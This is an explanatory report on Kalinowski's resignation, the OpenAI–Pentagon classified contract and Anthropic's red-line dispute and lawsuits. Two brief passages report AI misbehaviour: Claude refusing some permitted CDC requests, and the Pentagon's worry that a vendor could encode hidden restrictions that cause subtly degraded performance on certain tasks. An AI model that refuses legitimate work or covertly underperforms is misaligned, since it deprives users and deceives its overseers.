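# Caitlin Kalinowski's red lines and the safeguards in OpenAI's Pentagon contract

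## How OpenAI came to replace Anthropic on the Pentagon's classified networks

Caitlin Kalinowski was a hardware leader in the robotics division of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. She resigned on 7 March 2026, eight days after OpenAI agreed to run its models on the classified networks of the US Department of Defense. She named two red lines, meaning uses of a technology that a person or company says must not happen, whether or not a contract forbids them. Hers were surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization. OpenAI had published red lines of its own on the same two subjects. So had Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which had just lost its place at the Pentagon for insisting on them. The three sets of limits sound alike, but their wording differs, and the contract OpenAI signed differs again. (The Trump administration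 calls the Pentagon the Department of War, so that name turns up in titles and quotations.)

### The 2025 prototype agreements

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to four developers of large AI models: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, which the Pentagon was not obliged to spend. The stated aim was to develop "agentic" workflows, in which software carries out a chain of tasks without a person directing each step.

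The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* gives more detail, drawing on more than 400 pages that the outlet obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The companies agreed to build prototypes for work ranging from logistics to intelligence and "warfighting". They also agreed to brief the Pentagon on how they expected their models to develop and to take part in crisis simulations with its staff, and the Pentagon could brief them on its missions and the threats it faced. All four firms, including Anthropic, were therefore heavily involved in military work months before the public dispute over red lines.

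These deals were "other transactions", agreements for research and prototyping that fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rules. Their terms are whatever the parties negotiate, according to Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026). An agency can bargain for broad rights of use and a company for prohibitions, but neither gets these by default, so the exact wording matters a good deal.

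The contract's wording can change through a modification, a signed amendment to an existing agreement. A modification can add work, money or networks on which a model may run, and it can add or remove limits on use. The Intercept (2026) reported that modification P00003 expanded OpenAI's 2025 prototype deal. A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February 2026 indicates that OpenAI accepted a version of the modification that day. OpenAI and the Pentagon say the P00003 text the government released was only a draft. If OpenAI did accept the modification on 6 February, the expansion was agreed in writing three weeks before OpenAI announced anything.

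In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to move AI models onto classified networks, where staff do work that can include mission planning and weapons targeting. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told technology executives this at a White House event in February, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. At that point only Anthropic's models were available in classified settings, through other companies' platforms. OpenAI had just agreed to put ChatGPT on genai.mil, an unclassified network for more than 3 million department employees, and had dropped many of its usual restrictions to do so. A spokesperson said that expanding the arrangement would require a new or modified agreement.

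### Usage policies and "all lawful purposes"

A usage policy is a company's list of things customers may not do with its product. The company usually writes one policy for many customers and can revise it. A contract term is wording that both parties have signed and neither can change alone. A contract can also require the customer to follow the usage policy, which is how Anthropic's limits came to apply to the Pentagon.

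The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), from one of Anthropic's later lawsuits, describes the arrangement in its undisputed facts. The firms that supplied Claude to the Pentagon through their platforms accepted a looser version of Anthropic's policy than ordinary customers get. This version permitted analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The judge called this policy "a purely contractual limit" because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not see directly how the Pentagon used the model.

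An analysis in Lawfare pointed out that a company that contracts directly with the Pentagon has different leverage from one whose model is part of another contractor's platform. Anthropic supplied Claude through partners, while OpenAI dealt with the Pentagon directly. This difference is one reason to be careful about claiming outright that one company's safeguards were stronger than the other's.

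In a memorandum of 9 January, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, told the Pentagon to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" (Department of War, 2026). He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. This wording lets the government use a system for anything the law permits, regardless of the supplier's own policies. OpenAI's contract has "all lawful purposes", and the demand to Anthropic was for "all lawful uses", but the meaning is the same.

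A company's ban on a use of its model adds a restriction only if the law would otherwise allow that use, and an "all lawful purposes" clause, standing alone, removes the ban in exactly those cases. For example, agencies can buy Americans' location and browsing records from commercial sources without a warrant. A company can object to an agency running a model over millions of those records if it prohibits mass surveillance, but probably not if it has agreed to all lawful purposes without further limits.

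The limit also changes when the law changes, unless the contract is tied to the law as it stood on a given date, as OpenAI says its contract is. For weapons, many of the relevant rules are the Pentagon's own policy, which the Pentagon can rewrite. Defense One (2026) also noted that under Hegseth's wording, AI would have to meet only the legal standard that applies to military force in general.

Officials objected to a supplier having a say in operations; they did not defend the clause by saying they wanted to do the two things Anthropic prohibited. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the military had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement (Ford, *AI firm Anthropic rejects unrestricted US military use*, 2026). Jerry McGinn of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think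 tank, explained the ordinary procurement argument behind that objection to NPR. He said contractors do not usually tell the Pentagon how to use what it buys, because the two sides would then have to negotiate use cases in every contract (NPR, published by Michigan Public as *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic*, 2026).

That point seems fair for trucks and radios, but weaker for a product whose makers say it is not yet reliable enough for certain jobs. McGinn himself noted that AI is new and largely untested. If the Pentagon had no interest in either use, two written bans would have barely restricted it in practice. The fight makes more sense as one about who decides the unclear cases.

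### The ultimatum and the supply-chain threat

The Pentagon had been making this demand of Anthropic since the fall of 2025, when it told the company to drop every usage restriction as a condition of joining genai.mil. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. From December, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft contract language with Michael. Hegseth met Amodei in person on 24 February. According to the account the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted as undisputed, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised them. He set a deadline of 5:00 p.m. on Friday 27 February.

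Hegseth said he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it had not agreed to all lawful uses by then. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions.

A supply-chain risk designation is a formal finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars that supplier from defence work. Congress wrote the statute Hegseth first relied on to address the risk that an adversary might tamper with a national security system to spy on it or disrupt it. Before using the power, the secretary must determine in writing that exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The Pentagon may then exclude the company from contracts and subcontracts involving those systems. The statute does not let the secretary exclude the company from other agencies or order every defence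 contractor to stop dealing with it.

A second law, from 2018, gives agency heads a similar power over information technology, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. The Pentagon eventually used both laws. The California court ruled against the first designation in August 2026, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion under the second law in September. Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

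The direct loss to Anthropic was modest, since the contract was worth at most $200 million, which NPR compared with the company's revenue of about $14 billion. A designation, which no American company had received before, was a larger threat because it might damage Anthropic's business with the many firms that also sell to the military. Any other lab negotiating with the Pentagon that week could see the possible consequences of refusing.

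### From refusal to resignation

On 26 February, Amodei publicly refused the demand. He wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" accept it, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another provider if it wished. Michael replied on X that Amodei had a "God-complex". That evening Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff in an internal note that OpenAI was seeking its own classified deal. Michigan Public reported, citing an unnamed person familiar with the note, that Altman wanted the deal to exclude surveillance in the United States and autonomous weapons without human approval.

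On the morning of 27 February, Altman told CNBC that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. At 3:47 p.m. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation on X. He added that no military contractor could do any commercial business with Anthropic, a ban that went well beyond what the statute allows.

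Late that evening, Altman announced that OpenAI had reached an agreement for the classified network. The time stamp on Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Reaches Agreement With Pentagon to Deploy AI Models* (2026) corresponds to 10:12 p.m. in Washington, about five hours after Anthropic's deadline. The records The Intercept obtained include an amended OpenAI contract document with the same date.

On 28 February, OpenAI published a defence of the deal, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which quoted some of the contract's clauses. The quoted passage first allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", then sets limits that refer to existing law and policy. OpenAI had thus accepted the kind of wording that Anthropic refused. It argued that its red lines were still protected by those further clauses, by the technical checks it would run around the model, and by the restriction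 of the model to central cloud servers. It also claimed that the deal had more guardrails than any earlier classified deal, including Anthropic's.

OpenAI also opposed Anthropic's designation and asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. It would not comment on whether it was taking over Anthropic's work, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). Less than a day after Altman's post, Trump announced that the United States had carried out airstrikes on Iran alongside Israel.

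On 2 March, OpenAI updated its post with new contract language about surveillance. The new language rules out intentional domestic surveillance of U.S. persons, a legal category that broadly covers citizens, lawful permanent residents and U.S. organisations. It also mentions commercially acquired data, which the first version had not. OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service. Work for them would need "a new agreement", according to the post, or "a follow-on modification to our contract", according to a statement by Altman quoted in The Intercept (2026).

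On 4 March, Anthropic received Hegseth's formal letter of designation, dated the day before. That same morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote that "we are very close here". The Pentagon was still negotiating with a company it had just declared a danger to national security. OpenAI was also not the only replacement. xAI had won approval for classified work in the last week of February, and on 1 May the Pentagon signed agreements with seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, to put their systems on classified networks (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*).

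Kalinowski resigned on 7 March, five days after OpenAI revised the agreement's language on surveillance, one of her two concerns. Perhaps she thought the amended terms still fell short, since her lines call for court oversight and human authorization, and the published clauses may guarantee neither. Or she may have objected more to how OpenAI made the deal, which it announced hours after the government punished a competitor and had to amend within three days. Better clauses would address the first complaint but do little for the second, which more time and deliberation before signing might have addressed.

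## What Kalinowski said and how OpenAI answered

Kalinowski gave her reasons in a post of about 75 words on X and LinkedIn on Saturday 7 March, and in a shorter follow-up on X. Both are worded more carefully than most of the coverage they received.

### The post and the reply

*OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons* (Goldman, 2026) reproduces Kalinowski's whole post. She began by writing that she had resigned, that she cared about the robotics team and that the decision had not been easy. She then wrote that AI "has an important role in national security". She stated her objection in one sentence, naming "surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight" and "lethal autonomy without human authorization" as "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got". She closed by describing her decision as "about principle, not people" and expressing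 respect for Altman and the team.

Her complaint in that sentence is that the lines received too little thought. She did not write that the contract permits either use, or that OpenAI had crossed either line. She presumably also opposed crossing them, since she called them lines. But both lines come with a condition, a court in one case and a human decision in the other, and she accepted that AI has a place in national security, so she was not objecting to military work in general.

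She also did not say who should have deliberated, whether Altman and his executives, the board, the staff, or Congress and the public.

Her follow-up narrows this a little. Replying to another post, she wrote that "the announcement was rushed without the guardrails defined" and called this "a governance concern first and foremost", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's robotics hardware lead resigns following deal with the Department of Defense* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (2026) quotes one more sentence, in which she called these matters "too important for deals or announcements to be rushed".

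"Governance" most naturally means how a company makes its decisions. Kalinowski put that concern "first and foremost", which doesn't exclude others, so she may also have had doubts about the contract's terms. She applied "rushed" to deals as well as announcements, so it is hard to read her complaint as only about publicity.

Unlike her resignation post, Kalinowski's remark about guardrails concerns how to enforce the red lines, through means such as contract clauses or technical checks. She could have agreed with OpenAI about where the lines were and still thought the company had announced a deal without working out how to enforce them.

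It is less clear what she meant by "defined". She may have meant that OpenAI and the Pentagon had not yet agreed on the limits when Altman announced the deal, or that they had agreed but nobody had shown them to the staff or the public. In either case she was writing about the announcement of 27 February. In the passages that Engadget and Reuters quote, she gave no opinion on the revised surveillance language of 2 March.

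Kalinowski's remarks about her colleagues are the easiest to read too much into. Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026), a report by NPR, took them to mean that her concerns were more about process than about particular executives. That fairly summarizes her two posts together, but she contrasted "people" with "principle", which could mean a principle about surveillance and weapons or one about how a company should decide such things.

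### How headlines changed the complaint

Two outlets turned her complaint into a claim about what the deal allowed. eWeek's *OpenAI Robotics Leader Resigns, Says Ethical ‘Lines’ Were Crossed in Pentagon Deal* (2026) repeats the claim in its text, saying she believed lines "were crossed". It also quotes her sentence about deliberation and her reply about governance, but neither supports the headline. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Robotics Chief Caitlin Kalinowski Resigns Over "Rushed" Pentagon Defense Deal* claims she said the deal "crossed critical ethical lines". It also credits her with the word "opportunistic", but Goldman and eWeek both attribute that word to Altman, describing how the deal had looked.

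Saying that the lines were "crossed" is a factual claim about the contract, which anyone could test against its clauses. Kalinowski's complaint that they "deserved more deliberation" could be true even if the contract banned both uses perfectly. If two lawyers had written a ban without loopholes in one evening, an employee could still object that nobody else had been given time to check it. Because people rarely quit senior jobs over too little discussion, a reader might naturally suppose that she also thought the result was bad, and she may well have.

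The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026) made a subtler change. It kept her complaint about process, but described this as the process by which AI will "enter weapons systems and surveillance infrastructure". Kalinowski had not written that the deal would put AI into either. The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026) probably had the headline closest to her own words, and the article said she thought the deal "lacked enough deliberation".

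### OpenAI's confirmation

OpenAI confirmed the resignation the same day and gave reporters a two-sentence statement. The company described its agreement as "a workable path for responsible national security uses of AI" and as "making clear our red lines: no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons". It also recognised that people have "strong views about these issues" and promised to keep discussing them with employees, government, civil society and "communities around the world".

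Goldman, Michigan Public, Engadget and The Next Web all quote the red lines in exactly these words. Reuters paraphrased them as ruling out the use of OpenAI's technology in domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. None of the five reported any wording about human control, approval or responsibility as part of the March statement.

The phrase "human responsibility for the use of force" comes from Altman's 27 February post on X announcing the deal. That phrase and "no autonomous weapons" both summarise OpenAI's limits under the agreement, but they commit the company to different things. Human responsibility may mean only that somebody answers for the result. An autonomous weapon could meet that standard if a commander was accountable for deploying it, even if nobody approved the particular strike. Taken literally, "no autonomous weapons" rules out the weapon regardless of who is accountable.

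OpenAI's wording on surveillance also became stricter. When Altman announced the deal in February, he described the limit as one on *mass* domestic surveillance. OpenAI's statement to the press in March, after Kalinowski resigned, dropped the word "mass".

Counting Altman's reported note to staff of 26 February, OpenAI stated its position in three different ways in ten days: no autonomous weapons without human approval, human responsibility for the use of force, and no autonomous weapons. Kalinowski's "human authorization" is closest to the wording in the note, which she may well have read as a member of staff.

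The March wording doesn't support strong conclusions. A spokesperson was summarizing a long agreement in a few words for reporters and may have accidentally made it sound stricter. Only the contract binds the Pentagon. Still, the change in wording shows why a word like "guardrails" needs defining, because someone who had read only OpenAI's public summaries could not have said whether the company's limit on weapons was a ban or a rule about accountability.

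OpenAI's statement largely misses Kalinowski's point. The company replied that its agreement makes its red lines clear, which would rebut a claim that the deal allowed the two uses. But she had complained that the deal was rushed and that its guardrails were undefined when it was announced, and OpenAI responded to neither complaint. The closest it came was to promise further discussion with employees, which concerns the future. However, Altman had already publicly admitted that the deal was rushed, so a spokesperson perhaps had little left to concede.

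OpenAI told Engadget that it had no plans to replace Kalinowski. Engadget also wrote that the company "doesn't support the issues that Kalinowski brought up". This awkward paraphrase most likely means that OpenAI also opposes unsupervised surveillance and unauthorised killing. It does not show that the company rejected her criticism of the process.

### The correction of her job title

Early reports overstated Kalinowski's role. Reuters called her head of robotics and consumer hardware, and The Next Web wrote that she had led a division of that name. The Nightly's *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal*, which shares much of the Reuters story's text, gave her a different job title. Michigan Public called her a "member of technical staff". On 8 March Engadget corrected her title from "head of robotics" to "robotics hardware lead".

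OpenAI then issued its own correction, which The Decoder published on 9 March. The company said Kalinowski was responsible for hardware and operational matters within the Robotics Division, but was not a researcher, did not lead robotics engineering and was not the head of all robotics. Aditya Ramesh leads that division, and Peter Welinder heads a separate one for consumer hardware.

The correction seems accurate, since Goldman had reported on the day of the resignation that OpenAI hired Kalinowski to lead hardware under Ramesh. She was still a substantial figure. She had joined in November 2024 from Meta, where she led development of the Orion augmented-reality glasses. Before that, she had worked on virtual-reality headsets for more than nine years and at Apple for nearly six. At OpenAI, according to The Next Web, she built up a programme that included a San Francisco laboratory where about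 100 people collected data to train a robotic arm to do household chores.

OpenAI did not dispute anything she had written about the deal. Her rank matters because it affects how much she is likely to have known. Nothing in the company's description of her job involves government contracts, and she worked on robots, while the agreement covered models on classified cloud networks. Neither Goldman nor Reuters, which could not reach her for comment, reported whether she had read the contract. If she had not, "without the guardrails defined" may have meant that OpenAI had not defined them for people like her. That would be a reasonable complaint from an employee, but weaker evidence about what the signed document contained.

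### The May interview

Kalinowski returned to the subject in a long podcast interview with Lenny's Newsletter, *Why we’re at the beginning of the AI hardware boom*. Most of the interview is about robots, supply chains and memory prices, and the segment on why she left OpenAI lasts about two and a half minutes.

An automated summary of the episode, Video Highlight's *Why we're at the beginning of the AI hardware boom*, attributes her departure to governance issues in how OpenAI decided on partnerships with defence bodies. It also mentions respect for her former colleagues and a wish for transparency. Because a program wrote the summary, it cannot settle a question that depends on her exact wording. Like her March reply, it puts governance first, and it mentions no clause she found unacceptable.

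Two other passages bear on her attitude to military work. *Why we're at the beginning of the AI hardware boom* (2026), an unsigned write-up that dates the episode to 19 May, says she argued that the United States must rebuild its manufacturing to be safe militarily, and imagined an attack by 100,000 Chinese drones. This fits what she wrote in March about AI and national security. But Video Highlight reports that a speaker, apparently Kalinowski, personally chooses to avoid companies that make lethal technology, while accepting that others will see it differently. If that is right, she had a settled view about lethal systems that went beyond how companies approve contracts, but that would not mean she thought OpenAI's contract allowed such systems.

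### Three readings of her objection

Kalinowski's words fit three accounts of what she objected to. Her resignation also fits all three, so the way to tell them apart is to ask what would have kept her at OpenAI.

If she rejected the terms themselves, she would have believed that the contract left room for at least one of the two uses, and more weeks of discussion would have helped only if they had produced different clauses. She would also have found the revision of 2 March inadequate, since she left after it, and would presumably object just as much to another lab that signed similar terms after months of careful thought. Her mention of "principle" suggests this reading, as does her quite precise description of her lines, which she had no need to give if only the haste annoyed her. But in the March posts she didn't point to a clause or to a use that the contract permitted, as one would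 expect if she objected to the terms.

If Kalinowski objected to the process, she would have had reason to leave even if the clauses were excellent. Her objection would be that OpenAI committed itself to classified military work within about a day of its chief executive telling staff he was seeking a deal. Rewriting the surveillance language over a weekend would not have reassured her, because that was also done quickly. Her phrase "a governance concern first and foremost" fits this explanation. One would also expect her to keep talking about transparency and decision-making in later interviews, as the summary of the May episode suggests she did, and to be willing to accept the same contract from a company that had reached it slowly and openly. This explanation accounts less well for why she described the two lines in such detail, although she may have been naming what was at stake.

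Another possibility is that she objected to OpenAI announcing a deal before its terms were settled. The speed of the negotiation might then not have mattered to her, as long as the limits were complete when the deal was announced. She came close to saying this when she remarked that the announcement came "without the guardrails defined". This view would also let her withhold judgement on the final terms, which may be why she never wrote that they permitted anything. The revision of 2 March would support her objection, as a sign that the limits Altman announced on 27 February were unfinished.

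This last account does not easily explain the date of her resignation. By 7 March OpenAI had published and tightened its clauses, so the gap she complained of had at least narrowed. She may have thought the limits were still too vague, lost confidence in the people who set them, or needed a week to decide to give up her job. The account also depends on what the contract contained on the night of 27 February, which her posts cannot establish. If the limits were already complete and Altman merely left them out of his post, her criticism applies only to the announcement. If OpenAI and the Pentagon were still working them out, it applies to the deal as well.

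## The terms Anthropic demanded

Kalinowski named two red lines but did not specify any contract clauses. Anthropic's demands are much clearer because the company argued with the Pentagon over clauses for months. Its lawsuits have since made some of Amodei's correspondence with Michael public.

### Two exceptions to "all lawful uses"

According to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened its California lawsuit on 9 March, the company "substantially agreed" to let the Pentagon use Claude for all lawful purposes except mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The contract would have prohibited both even where they were legal.

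Anthropic described the exceptions slightly differently at different times. In his public refusal of 26 February, Amodei called them "mass domestic surveillance" and "fully autonomous weapons". He defined the latter as weapons that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. In the complaint, the company described the second exception as lethal autonomous warfare "without human oversight".

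These phrases probably mean the same thing, but both leave room for argument. Suppose a drone picks and attacks its own targets while an operator watches a screen and can call off the attack. That drone has some human oversight, and it arguably does not take humans out of the loop entirely. Neither phrase plainly requires a person to approve each strike. "Mass" is also vague, since Amodei did not say how many people or records surveillance would have to cover to count as mass surveillance. A finished contract would have needed to settle such cases or specify who would settle them.

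### Amodei's reason for each exception

Much of the surveillance that worried Amodei is legal, including the government's purchases of Americans' personal records without a warrant. Each record reveals little on its own. A location record might show that a phone was near a hospital, and a browsing record that somebody read about a disease. An investigator could combine the two, but only for a few people at a time. Amodei wrote that powerful AI could do this automatically and at massive scale, producing "a comprehensive picture of any person's life". In his view, such surveillance is legal only because the law has not caught up with the technology.

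He gave the Pentagon a more technical reason in private. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quotes Anthropic's concern that Claude might be "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Anthropic's complaint added that AI surveillance is more prone to mistakes than traditional methods and can amplify them. A better model would ease the worry about mistakes but worsen the first one, because it would be better at piecing together information about people.

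An obvious objection to the argument about outdated law is that Congress should change the law, rather than a company doing it by contract. Amodei did not really answer this, beyond noting that buying records had drawn opposition from both parties in Congress. But a company that declines to sell a service is not making law. The Pentagon could still buy from another company, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

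Amodei wanted the weapons exception because current models are too unreliable. Anthropic had not trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare. A language model samples its answers from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different responses, and some will be wrong but worded confidently. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) points out that an error in a weapon could contribute to the death of American service members or civilians. Amodei also argued that without proper oversight autonomous weapons could not match the judgement of trained troops, and that the guardrails they would need don't yet exist.

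The second exception could therefore be revised if the technology improved, unlike the first. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and said the Pentagon had not accepted Anthropic's offer to work with it on research to make the systems more reliable. If that research succeeded, most of his objection would disappear. A better model would not change his objection to mass surveillance, which he called "incompatible with democratic values".

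### What the military could still do

Outside the two exceptions, Anthropic's terms were permissive. Amodei supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence. He called partly autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, "vital to the defense of democracy". The Pentagon was already using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, and Anthropic had made the government versions of Claude less likely to refuse military requests than the ordinary product.

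Pentagon officials had also accepted both limits in 2025, though they found them intolerable in 2026. The limits were in force when a Pentagon agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. Amodei wrote that, to Anthropic's knowledge, the limits had not hindered the military in adopting its models. Hegseth's side could answer that past experience is a poor guide, since the Pentagon was planning to use AI far more widely.

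### Why Anthropic would not take the Pentagon's wording

The Pentagon first demanded "all lawful uses" for genai.mil, then later in 2025 extended the demand to every existing and future deployment of Claude. According to the complaint, the Pentagon also sent Anthropic partial contract language containing the phrase.

The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026) quotes emails between Michael and Amodei that became public in the summer of 2026. Michael told Amodei that his guardrails were "just not workable" and offered "one more chance to align on core principles". Amodei replied that American law does permit some domestic surveillance, and that the Pentagon's draft seemed to "completely remove our redlines".

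Buying and combining personal records can be lawful, so the Pentagon could have done what Amodei feared without breaking a promise to obey the law. Anthropic wanted the contract to limit this even where the law did not.

Michael also wrote that "there is no distinction in our world between weapons that are defensive or offensive". Amodei had apparently tried to draw that distinction, perhaps so that Claude could help with missile defence. Michael's refusal is understandable, because the same interceptor or targeting software can often serve both purposes. But it ruled out one of the more promising compromises, since missile defence is the case where waiting for a human is most dangerous and a mistake is least likely to kill civilians.

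The two sides may have come closer at the end. After the designation, Amodei wrote that they had been having "productive conversations" about work that would respect both exceptions, and Michael had told him by email that they were near agreement. Either the Pentagon was ready to accept some version of the exceptions, or Anthropic had found a softer wording it could accept. In both cases, a contract that added terms to "all lawful uses" may have been on offer.

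### The Pentagon's fear of a veto

The Pentagon denied wanting to do either of the things Anthropic prohibited. Officials argued instead that the law decides what the military may do, and that a supplier who adds restrictions takes part of that decision for itself. Hegseth wrote on X that Anthropic's real aim was to "seize veto power" over operational decisions, which he said belonged to the commander-in-chief and the American people, not "unelected tech executives". In a four-page memorandum of 2 March, Michael wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law".

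The argument is serious, apart from the insults. Voters can remove a president who misuses the military, but they have no say over who runs Anthropic. If every supplier wrote its own ethical limits into its contracts, commanders would have to keep track of a different set of rules for each tool.

Officials also worried that they had come to depend on one company. Ma (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* that defence leaders had realised how indispensable Anthropic was and saw a risk of losing access. A conversation in early December seems to have increased this worry. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks* that Michael asked Amodei to imagine hypersonic missiles heading for the United States and was outraged by his answer. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated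 the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026) reported that the two sides gave "starkly different accounts" of a discussion about a hypothetical attack.

Michael later gave his version in a sworn declaration, which the California court summarized. He said Anthropic's leaders told him at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its red lines. This was the basis for his claim that Anthropic wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain".

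If Michael's account is right, he had a point. A flat ban keeps the supplier out of individual operations because the answer is always no. If the supplier offers to waive the ban in an emergency, someone has to ask permission, and the supplier is then deciding about a live operation. Anthropic may have meant the offer as flexibility, but a military officer could easily hear it as a veto.

Michael's other evidence was weaker. He cited an unnamed Anthropic executive who, in a conversation with a software vendor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The court found no evidence of whether the executive's concern was ethical, legal or about Claude's ability to do the job, and Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. The government also cited Claude's refusal of some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025. The agency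 had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem.

### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic denied ever asking for an approval role. Amodei wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), published the day after the formal designation arrived, that the exceptions "relate to high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". The company would agree in advance that Claude was not for certain kinds of work, but would have no say in how commanders used it for everything else. Amodei said Anthropic had never objected to a particular military operation.

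The company also argued that it could not exercise a veto even if it wanted one. Once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A deployed model does not update itself, and to replace it Anthropic must deliver a new one, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before approving. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic enforced the two limits partly through safeguards built into Claude, which would be closer to a veto, but the California court found that the limits were purely contractual for military users. The court also saw no evidence that the company had sought any control over operations beyond the usage policy.

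This rules out Anthropic switching Claude off in the middle of a battle, but it does not fully resolve the Pentagon's concern. Anthropic trains each model before handing it over and conceded in its appeal brief that it can influence the model's behaviour at that stage. The Pentagon told the appeals court that the company might encode restrictions on lawful uses that officials could not monitor, according to Courthouse News Service. Testing would catch open refusals but might miss slightly worse performance on certain tasks.

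However, the same is true of any company's model, including OpenAI's. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, but still claimed that it could not trust Anthropic in particular, because of the company's public criticism and its conduct in the negotiations. Anthropic replied that a real saboteur would have quietly signed whatever the Pentagon wanted. That seems right about sabotage. A customer can still reasonably prefer a supplier that doesn't criticize it publicly, but that is a reason to choose another supplier, which the Pentagon was always free to do.

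### Where the lawsuits stand

Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws to punish it for refusing the Pentagon's terms, and challenges to the use of the second law go straight to the D.C. Circuit. Both cases contest the punishment, and neither asks a court to put the exceptions into a contract. Anthropic accepts that the Pentagon may pick its suppliers and negotiate its own terms, so even a complete victory would not oblige the Pentagon to accept limits on surveillance or weapons.

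In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the government's actions in March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its speech, and had denied it a fair chance to respond before acting. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act counted against him because it implied that Claude was essential to national security, only days before he called Anthropic a danger to national security.

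The D.C. Circuit has been more deferential to the government. In April it declined to suspend the second designation during the case, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in military procurement during a war. At the hearing in May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in the supplier might justify the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called it "a spectacular overreach".

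The court divided the same way on 25 September, with Henderson dissenting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Katsas's majority opinion, which found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national-security risk. The ruling left the Pentagon free to exclude Anthropic but did not overturn the California judgment, which concerns a different statute.

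On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Morse's reason was that the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

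## Surveillance of Americans: the three positions compared

Kalinowski, Anthropic and OpenAI all objected to surveillance of Americans, but they drew the line differently. Kalinowski objected to surveillance "without judicial oversight", so her line depends on whether a court is involved. Anthropic's exception and the red line OpenAI announced in February depend on scale, since both companies ruled out "mass" domestic surveillance.

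These tests can give opposite answers. A programme that collected the phone records of every household in the country would plainly be mass surveillance, but Kalinowski's words wouldn't rule it out if a judge had approved it. If an analyst followed one journalist's movements for a month without asking a judge, that would cross Kalinowski's line, but it wouldn't be mass surveillance.

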